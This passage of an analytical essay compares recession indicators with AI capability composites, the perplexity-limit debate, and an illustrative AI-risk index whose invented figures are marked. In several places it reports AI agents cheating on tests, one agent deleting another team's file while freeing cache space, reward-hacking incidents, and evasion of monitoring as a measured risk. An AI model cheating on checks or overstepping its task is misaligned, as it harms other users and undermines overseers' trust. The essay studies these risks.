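| Energy, savings and public spending | Add them to an equation that predicts the CEI from the LEI | The error for 2023 shrinks, and errors in other years do not grow |

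The second and third tests need to be separate because ISM new orders and consumer expectations are surveys and also enter the index by level. Entering them by level caused the false alarm if it disappears when they enter by their changes instead, while the surveys themselves caused it if it disappears only when other data replace them.

A revised index that passes has still been adjusted to fit a known failure. Its results before the 2001 and 2007 recessions therefore matter more than its results for 2023, since any economist could now design an index that doesn't signal a recession in 2023.

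### Other indicators that misled

Other indicators and forecasts also signaled a recession. Two-year Treasury yields rose above ten-year yields in July 2022, and three-month yields did so in October. Both are classic recession signals, and both gaps were still there a year later. In October 2022 a Bloomberg Economics model put the probability of a recession within a year at 100%. Reuters noted that economists had generally been forecasting a recession since 2022, though most had changed their minds by August 2023.

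The Sahm rule also gave a false alarm in 2024. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The figures for July 2024 met that condition, partly because immigration and other growth in the labor force had added job seekers faster than employers hired them. Layoffs stayed low and the economy kept growing.

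These failures were not independent. The LEI contains an interest rate spread, and many forecasters watch both the LEI and the yield curve, so their agreement in 2022 was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### The signals of 2025

The 3Ds rule next signaled a recession in the figures for May 2025. The Conference Board (2025) revised the LEI's decline for April, when share prices dropped, from 1.0% to 1.4%. After another small fall in May, the LEI was down 2.7% over six months, or 5.3% at an annual rate. The Conference Board said that the decline had triggered the recession signal, but in the same release said that it did not anticipate a recession. It expected growth to slow to 1.6% for the year. It overrode the rule again for the August figures.

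Its judgment was right. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025, and The Conference Board (2026) puts growth for the whole year at 2.1%. The economy was still expanding in the third quarter of 2026, for which Econbrowser reports growth of 4.3% on a measure that also uses income data.

After the June 2026 revision, the CEI shows growth of only 0.2% between May and November 2025, because employment was much weaker than output. The LEI's recession warning was false, but the parts of the economy that the CEI measures nearly stalled. For anyone trying to predict the CEI, the LEI would have been more useful in 2025 than in 2023.

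The second false signal, in 2025, helps to test the explanations for the first. The effects of pandemic savings and the shift back to services had largely faded by then, so they don't easily explain it. The inverted yield curve doesn't either, because ten-year yields and the federal funds rate were almost equal that spring and the spread contributed almost nothing. Pessimistic consumers and persistently weak factory orders were again among the main causes. This recurrence suggests a lasting cause in the surveys, or in the way the index uses them.

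Recent business spending on AI and data centers may have added to the problem, because it has supported growth and the LEI registers only part of it. The LEI's orders data cover American manufacturers, so they omit imported servers, and its building permits data cover housing, not data centers.

### What has changed since

The Conference Board has not redesigned the index. Its June 2026 release lists the same ten components as in 2022, with no new measure of services. The components that entered by level still appear to do so, and the threshold for the 3Ds rule is −4.3%, almost the same as the −4.2% of September 2023.

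The changes the Conference Board did make are technical. In September 2023 it replaced LIBOR with SOFR, a newer benchmark for overnight lending, in one part of the Leading Credit Index for data from 2020 onward. It also moved the annual benchmark revision from January to June, starting in 2026. It made a larger change in how it presents a signal. In 2022 and 2023 it issued a dated recession forecast based on the LEI's decline, while in 2025 it reported the rule's signal alongside its own contrary forecast.

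A good argument for leaving the components alone is that earlier overhauls, made after each disappointment, improved the index's past record and so made that record less informative. The false alarm of 2022 to 2024 is still visible in the published history. But The Conference Board could keep that history and also publish a trial version, either adding a services series or using changes in the survey readings, and run both until the next recession.

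The index still behaves as it did at the end of 2023. In its release for January 2026, The Conference Board (2026) reported that the LEI had fallen by 1.3% over six months, even though seven of its ten components had risen.

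## How existing AI composites are built

The best-known AI composites combine test scores and differ mainly in how they set the weights. The research group Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate how much each test counts in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses fixed weights for its Intelligence Index. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives ten mental abilities a weight of 10% each to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches a well-educated adult across all ten.

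| | Epoch index | Intelligence Index | AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Present general capability | Present ability in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge | The abilities of a well-educated adult |
| Components | About 40 tests | Nine tests | Ten abilities |
| Weights | Estimated from the scores | Fixed by the publisher | Equal |
| Revision | Re-estimated as results arrive | New versions, sometimes several in a month | Testers can substitute newer tests |

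All three correspond to the CEI. They describe what models can do now, and none is paired with a later event that a high reading should precede.

### The formula behind the Epoch index

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its value on the index. D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch shows this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

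| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but it saturates sooner.

The formula comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. It gives each model a single capability score, so Koopmans's comparison of the reference cycle to Spearman's one mental factor applies almost literally to the Epoch index. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very good in its own field.

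Epoch assumes that scores scatter around the expected score p with a standard deviation of 2s√(p(1 − p)), where s is the test's noise level. A one-point increase in capability raises the expected score by αp(1 − p). The square of the ratio of this increase to the standard deviation measures how informative a score is about the model, and it is proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 for a score of 50% and 0.0099 for a score of 99%, so a score of 99% is only about 4% as informative. A saturated test therefore loses its influence without anyone setting weights by hand, whereas the LEI's method would increase the factor of a series that had stopped moving.

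Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Its composite uses 41 of them, according to Epoch's *Overview*. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards. For older tests, it uses model developers' own reports, which may include only flattering results. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value in the composite.

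### Linking tests that share no models

Most tests saturate within one to three years, so the best models of 2022 and 2026 have few useful tests in common. The method for comparing them comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). Epoch AI compares the method to chess ratings, which can describe both a puzzle's difficulty and a player's strength.

Suppose three models have taken three tests, and every test has a slope of 0.1.

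| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% | – |
| Model B | – | 70% | 20% |
| Model C | – | – | 60% |

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Model A's 80% score puts it 13.9 points above the easy test, and its 30% score puts it 8.5 points below the middle one. The middle test is therefore 22.3 points harder than the easy one. Model B's scores put the hard test another 22.3 points above the middle one. If we set Model A at 130, the tests have difficulties of 116.1, 138.5 and 160.8. Model B is then at 146.9, and Model C, which is 4.1 points above the hard test, is at 164.9.

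Models A and C have no test in common, yet the method places them 35 points apart. It also predicts that Model A would score 4% on the hard test and Model C 99% on the easy one, so running those two tests would reveal very little. The weak point is Model B, the only link between the older and newer tests, because any error in its scores directly affects Model C's placement. With real data, Epoch has many such links but also has to estimate the slopes.

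### Why old values change

Suppose a fourth model scores 80% on the middle test and 50% on the hard one. Its scores imply that the hard test is only 13.9 points harder than the middle test, compared with 22.3 from Model B's scores. If both models count equally, the best estimate is the average, 18.1. Model C's value drops from 164.9 to 160.6 and Model B's drops by about two points, although nobody has retested either model.

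The choice of scale can also change old values. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places all other models relative to them. If GPT-5 and a new model are 2 and 3.5 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the underlying scale, the new model's value is 130 + 20 × 3.5/2, or 165. If later results put GPT-5 at 2.2 units and the new model stays at 3.5, the new model's value drops to about 162.

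Epoch warns that a model's index value may shift slightly even when its own scores haven't changed. The LEI's past values change in a similar way, but The Conference Board recalculates its factors once a year on an announced date, while new scores can change the Epoch index at any time. Epoch has also changed the method itself. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the latest change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

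Anyone who forecasts the index has to allow for such changes. A question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, uses the latest official values at the end of the year. If the meaning of the scores has changed by then, the person who settles the bets may adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous.

The uncertainty is large enough to affect comparisons over a few months. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, a value of 136.6 with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The highest value on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since o1-mini came out in September 2024, so the interval's 5-point width equals about four months of progress.

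That trend has been steady. Adding 14 points a year to o1-mini's value gives about 165 in September 2026, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released by early that month. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace had nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but advised caution about values from before 2023.

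### Fixed weights and frequent versions

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026) divides its index into four categories, each with 25% of the weight.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
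| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka, whose website explains the index, lists Mistral Large 4's scores in the four categories as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average, allowing for rounding, is the model's total score of 26.0.

Artificial Analysis does not adjust for how widely each test's scores vary, so the published weights are not a reliable guide to each test's influence. Suppose the leading models are 30 points apart on a test with 5% of the weight and 4 points apart on one with 15%. The first test can separate their totals by 1.5 points, and the second by only 0.6. The LEI uses standardization factors to prevent this.

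Artificial Analysis has to convert the AA-Briefcase result because it is an Elo rating, which comes from comparing two models' work at a time. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. It also freezes each model's rating on the day the model is added. This keeps old index values stable, unlike those of the Epoch index, but as Raschka notes, ratings published later can differ from the ones used in the index.

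The components of the Artificial Analysis index change far more often than the LEI's. Artificial Analysis has used nine versions since January 2026, four of which it introduced in September. It has replaced four of the nine tests in the August version with newer editions and dropped the other five.

Scores from different major versions of the index are not directly comparable. The May figures come from a copy of the rankings on lmlearning.cn, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and the June figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

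| Model | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 (May, version 4.0) | 56 (June, version 4.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 (May, version 4.0) | 55 (June, version 4.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 (early September) | 57 (November, version 5) |

The last row combines two Artificial Analysis articles, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The second puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

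When models are compared only within the same version, GPT-6 Astra was about five points above Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-6.2 Astra was five points above GPT-6 Astra, for a total gain of about ten points. The published scores alone would suggest that progress had almost stopped, because the best model in May scored 61 and the second-best in November scored 62. The ten-point total is approximate because points in different versions may not represent equal gains. The publisher could provide a better link by scoring the same models under both versions and publishing the average difference.

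Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for individual professions, and their weights have a clearer basis. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in the profession's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, for example, carrying out multi-step work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

### Ten equal abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%.

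The definition specifies tasks, and testers may use whatever tests best represent those tasks at the time. This should make the definition last longer than a fixed list of tests. But testers who choose different tests may get different scores for the same model.

Equal weights are harder to defend here than in the LEI, where the components are alternative signs of the same movement. The ten abilities are parts of a whole, and a model may be unable to do a job if it lacks one of them. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would have given GPT-5 a total of zero. That total would understate what GPT-5 can do, but it would better reflect whether a model can replace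 a person.

### When the tests disagree

The order of models in a composite can depend on details unrelated to the models. In 2024 Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied this problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They examined seven composites that average scores and eleven that average rankings. The more the tests disagreed about which models were best, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

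For example, if Model A scores 80 and 40 on two tests and Model B scores 70 and 48, A leads by an average of 60 to 59. If the first test is then doubled in length with easy questions that both models get right, the scores on it become 90 and 85, and B leads by 66.5 to 65, although each test still ranks the models as before. If A had been ahead on both tests, no such change could have put B in front. A varied set of tests covers more of what people care about, but its overall ranking is less stable because the tests are more likely to rank models differently.

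Later methods have dealt with part of this problem. The Epoch index estimates a slope for each test, so a test does not gain influence just because its scores are more spread out. But rescaling cannot remove a real disagreement between tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch found a large common factor in the scores and a second factor on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out.

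The leading models of September 2026 show the effect on a ranking.

| | Epoch index | Epoch software score | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | 66 |

GPT-6 Astra led one composite by two points and trailed in the other by five. It also scored a record 170 on Epoch's separate mathematics scale. Neither publisher made a mistake, but a legislator who needs one number for "the best model" should know that the choice of tests can decide which model ranks first. A buyer who wants software written should look at the software scores.

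### How testers run the test

A component's value also depends on the software that presents the test to the model and returns its answers. Two OpenAI models each have two recorded results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports the earlier pair.

| | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
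| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The newer model gained 7.6 points in the standard setup but 0.1 in the adapted setup, because the test was already saturated there. If a composite gave ARC-AGI-3 a weight of 10%, switching setups would change GPT-6.2 Astra's total by three points, more than its two-point lead over Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index.

Epoch's formula does not remove the problem. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a score of 70.3% would put the model four points above the test's difficulty. A score of 100%, which Epoch treats as 99.9%, would put it 33 points above, though the model's other scores would pull the estimate down. The two models' adapted results are also identical under that rule.

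The choice of setup depends on what the index is meant to measure. The adapted result is better evidence of what a company with good engineers could get from the model, so a safety regulator should probably use it. The standard result is fairer for comparing developers. An index should choose one setup in advance, because mixing them could make a software change look like a jump in capability.

Smaller changes can also affect scores. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit on a coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code had been failing. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers. Scores rose slightly across the updated tests, and the rankings stayed largely the same.

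### What the composites leave out

None of the three composites includes computing power, revenue or incidents. Epoch states that test results are its only data, and Artificial Analysis reports each model's running cost separately. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines different kinds of series, such as research papers, private investment and infrastructure, but it ranks countries and does not measure the progress of the technology.

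Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements could go into a broader index, but Anthropic publishes them separately, which is sensible while nobody knows how to weight computing power against lapses in oversight.

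There is also little evidence that the composites can predict anything. Ho and colleagues used their method to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations, but they forecast capability as their own model defines it. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the research organization METR. At 14 points a year, task length would double about every four months. But both series were rising, so the match alone does not show that one helps predict the other.

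*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by comparing six ways of forecasting test scores on data from 38 models. Some methods predicted a model's score directly from its release date or computing power. Others first predicted a summary measure, either the first principal component of several tests or an Elo rating from human votes, and then predicted the score from that.

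For their published forecasts they used the method based on the Elo rating. They expected the best AI agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the start of 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best result at about that time. The forecast was fairly good, but it only predicted another test score. None of the three composites has yet been tested the way Auerbach tested the LEI, by taking something people care about for its own sake and checking whether the index improves on forecasts made from its past values alone.

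Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories make much more use of a single measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training, called pretraining. The model reads the text one fragment at a time and gives a probability to each fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

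L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of fragments, and perplexity is e^L. Lower values are better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely fragments.

OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and now calculates it on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt common limits and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that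 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a similar call a week later for safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity has two advantages over test scores. Models are not close to its limit, so it has kept showing progress while ordinary tests saturated within months. A laboratory can also measure it before the later stages of training, which makes it the nearest thing to a leading indicator among the measures discussed here.

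Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. It does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward good results. Developers can change the number by how they arrange training or format the test. A cap on loss would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

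The figures he published strongly support the first objection. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) sets them out in a table, where the last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. Loss does seem to matter between models with similar later training, since GPT-4.5 is ten points ahead of GPT-4o and neither is a reasoning model. Three Claude Sonnet models also have nearly equal losses but different capability values, at 130, 133 and 140.

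Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organization, Anthropic's index uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Still, Epoch's public index scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures, so the main result probably does not depend on the private tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports tracking perplexity but sees the same gap in it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit expressed only in loss would have reflected almost none of the progress in that period. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure is more useful now than it would have been in 2025.

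He also points out that different ways of splitting text into fragments give different scores. Suppose one model divides a passage into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. Another divides it into 200 fragments and predicts the passage equally well. Its average loss is 225/200, or 1.125, so it looks 25% worse. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this, but each laboratory also tests on its own private code. Kaplan therefore thinks the slopes of the curves can be compared, but not their levels. A common limit would have to be a level, and the laboratories would report it themselves, as banks did with LIBOR.

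Nobody knows where to put the limit either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The value of 0.76 for open mathematical problems is known only because OpenAI has already passed it.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Kaplan says Pachocki's limits would use loss together with other measurements. Kaplan wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier in their essay. Evaluators inside the laboratories could run every laboratory's models on the same unpublished text and calculate the loss per character, which would make the loss levels comparable for the first time.

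## A worked example with AI indicators

The published AI composites leave out computing power, revenue and incidents. A small quarterly index can combine these with test scores, but calculating it with the LEI's method causes four problems, which its makers can fix.

### The target and the signs

Suppose an independent body counts the incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions and causes a death or a loss of more than $10 million. The index is meant to give advance warning when the count for the next four quarters will be at least double the count for the previous four. A rise in any of its six components raises the index.

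| Component | Why a rise should come before more incidents |
|---|---|
| Capability: the highest value on Epoch's index | More capable agents get harder jobs and can do more damage |
| The best score on a hard test | It can reveal new abilities that older tests miss |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | More chips can run more agents |
| AI company revenue | Customers are handing over more work |
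| The rate at which agents cheat on tests | Agents that break rules in tests may also break them at work |
| Severe incidents that users report | Small failures may come before large ones |

The sign for capability is the most debatable, because a more capable model might also make fewer mistakes. But The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if models cheat at the same rate.

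### The data

A dagger marks an invented number.

| Component | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 147.1 | 150 | 154† | 157† | 161† | 166 | 174 |
| Hard test, % | 62† | 68† | 71† | 79† | 84† | 94† | 95† |
| Chips sold, millions of H100-equivalents | 2.7† | 3.4† | 4.4† | 5.2† | 6.8† | 8.2† | 10.7† |
| Revenue, $ billion a year | 10† | 13 | 18† | 21† | 29† | 40 | 55† |
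| Cheating rate, % | 33† | 30† | 25† | 23† | 19† | 15† | 7.1 |
| Severe incidents | 8† | 14† | 20† | 30† | 42† | 45† | 50† |

Only seven of the 42 figures are published, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about the actual risk in 2026.

The latest capability value is 174, a record score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. The four published values come from different dates, and Epoch may have recalculated its scale between those dates, so a real index should take all four from one release.

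Epoch AI converts each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing how many 8-bit operations it can perform per second. The estimates in Epoch's *AI chip production* for the third quarter of 2024 add up to about 1.36 million H100-equivalents. The invented figures continue from there at the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch found, with some variation. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error that large in one quarter but not the next would change the component by 40%, more than its typical quarterly growth.

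The revenue figures are for OpenAI alone. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its annualized revenue at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. A real index would include more companies and would have to define revenue the same way for all of them. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that some annualized figures extrapolate from the latest month and others from a whole quarter. For a company growing 30% a quarter, the first method gives a figure about 9% higher, so switching to it would look like a burst of growth.

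The 7.1% cheating rate comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which Gray Swan, a security company, gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using. The rate is the average for the four models in the tracker's newest reports, two from OpenAI (0.8% and 1.1%) and two from Google (8.0% and 18.6%). The average would have been very different in a quarter when only one of these companies released models.

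For incidents, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports from users, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. The invented counts up to June 2026, with seven more for the first quarter of 2025, add up to 121. Nobody has verified the reports.

### Applying the LEI's method

The Conference Board uses simple differences for series already in percent, and this example does the same for the hard test and the cheating rate. It also uses differences for capability, because Epoch's scale has an arbitrary zero, which would make a percentage change meaningless. The other three indicators use the LEI's symmetric percentage change.

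The table shows the changes, their standard deviations and the resulting factors.

| Component | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | Standard deviation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.89 | 0.300 |
| Hard test | 6.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.27 | 0.173 |
| Chips | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 18.7 | 26.5 | 4.27 | 0.133 |
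| Revenue | 26.1 | 32.3 | 15.4 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 6.70 | 0.084 |
| Cheating | −3.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −7.9 | 2.03 | 0.279 |
| Incidents | 54.5 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 18.19 | 0.031 |

In the last quarter, capability contributed 0.300 × 8, or 2.40. The hard test added 0.17, chips 3.51, revenue 2.67 and incidents 0.33, while the fall in cheating subtracted 2.20. The total is 6.87.

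The LEI's trend adjustment requires a coincident index, and none exists for AI. Suppose the makers instead use the number of people who work with AI agents, and that this number grows by 5% a quarter. The combined index grows by 7.44 a quarter on average, so the adjustment is 5 − 7.44, or −2.44.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before adjustment | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
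| Growth after adjustment | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Level (Q2 2025 = 100) | 105.7 | 111.3 | 115.9 | 122.8 | 129.1 | 135.0 |

The makers' rule is to warn when the index has risen by more than 12% over two quarters and at least half of its components are rising. The largest two-quarter rise is 11.5%, so there is no warning. Capability made its biggest jump in the last quarter, but the index grew more slowly than average.

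The factors are very uncertain. With only six changes, a component's true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, even if the changes follow a bell curve.

Data processing can also distort them. Nvidia's financial quarters end a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming constant sales within each period. Each calendar quarter is then a mixture of two financial quarters. If the original changes were independent, mixing would reduce their standard deviation by about a quarter and make the factor about a third larger before rescaling, so chips would gain influence only because of the conversion.

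### A test that stops moving

The hard test is nearly saturated at 95%. Suppose it rises to 97% over the next six quarters, with changes of 1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 percentage points, while the other components repeat their earlier changes. The makers then recalculate the factors from those six quarters.

| Component | Original factor | After six quarters of saturation | With a replacement test |
|---|---|---|---|
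| Capability | 0.300 | 0.136 | 0.284 |
| Hard test | 0.173 | 0.626 | 0.217 |
| Chips | 0.133 | 0.060 | 0.126 |
| Revenue | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.080 |
| Cheating | 0.279 | 0.126 | 0.264 |
| Incidents | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The saturated test now has 63% of the total weight. A half-point rise in its score, perhaps one or two more correct answers, counts as much as a 2.3-point gain on Epoch's index.

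The damage to the other components may be worse. Since the factors must sum to one, the other components' factors all shrink by more than half. If the last quarter of 2026 were repeated with no change in the test score, the index would grow by 3.0 before the trend adjustment, compared with 6.7 under the original factors. A warning threshold set in percent would be much harder to reach.

A retirement rule, such as replacing a test once its best score passes 90%, prevents this. In this example, the best score passes 90% in the third quarter of 2026, so a new test replaces the old one in the fourth. ARC-AGI-3 is a candidate, and its best score with the standard setup rose by 7.6 points between September and November. The index is built by chaining changes in scores, so the difference in level between the two tests doesn't affect it.

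With 7.6 in place of 1.0, and the factors in the last column, growth before the trend adjustment is 8.0 in the last quarter. This is above the average of 7.6, so the quarter changes from slower than average to faster. However, the rule cannot make a point on one test equal to a point on another. The makers also need several tests in reserve. For example, with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, ARC-AGI-3 would already have been past the 90% limit when it entered.

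### One cause counted three times

Capability, chips and revenue all depend on how much money goes into AI. Companies spend their revenue on computing power to train better models, which bring in more revenue. Josh You of Epoch reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If investors lost interest, these three of the six components would probably weaken together, and the index would count this as three separate pieces of evidence.

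The makers can fix this by putting the three spending components in one group before setting the weights. Each component gets a third of its previous weight, and the makers then rescale all the factors to sum to one. The index now has four equal parts: the spending group, the hard test, cheating and incidents. A change in spending that used to move half of the index now moves a quarter of it. A stricter version would also rescale the group, because the average of the three spending components varies about 17% less than a single component.

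Growth drops to 3.8 in the last quarter, the slowest of the six. The group grows faster than in any earlier quarter, but its weight is now lower, so it does less to offset the fall in cheating.

The hard test arguably belongs in the group too, since more computing power also helps models pass new tests. Six quarters of data are too few to settle this, so the makers have to group components by reasoning about causes, as the economists did when they chose series from different parts of the economy.

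### Opposite movements in one number

The total grew most slowly in the quarter when capability rose the most and cheating fell the most. A user who saw only the total would think very little had happened. The remedy is to calculate one index for capability, from the spending group and the hard test, and another for harm, from cheating and incidents.

| Factor | One grouped index | Capability index | Harm index |
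|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.140 | 0.249 | – |
| Chips | 0.062 | 0.110 | – |
| Revenue | 0.040 | 0.070 | – |
| Hard test | 0.322 | 0.571 | – |
| Cheating | 0.392 | – | 0.900 |
| Incidents | 0.044 | – | 0.100 |

The next table compares growth before the trend adjustment in all the versions so far.

| Version | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
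| Original | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Replacement test | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Grouped | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Capability index | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
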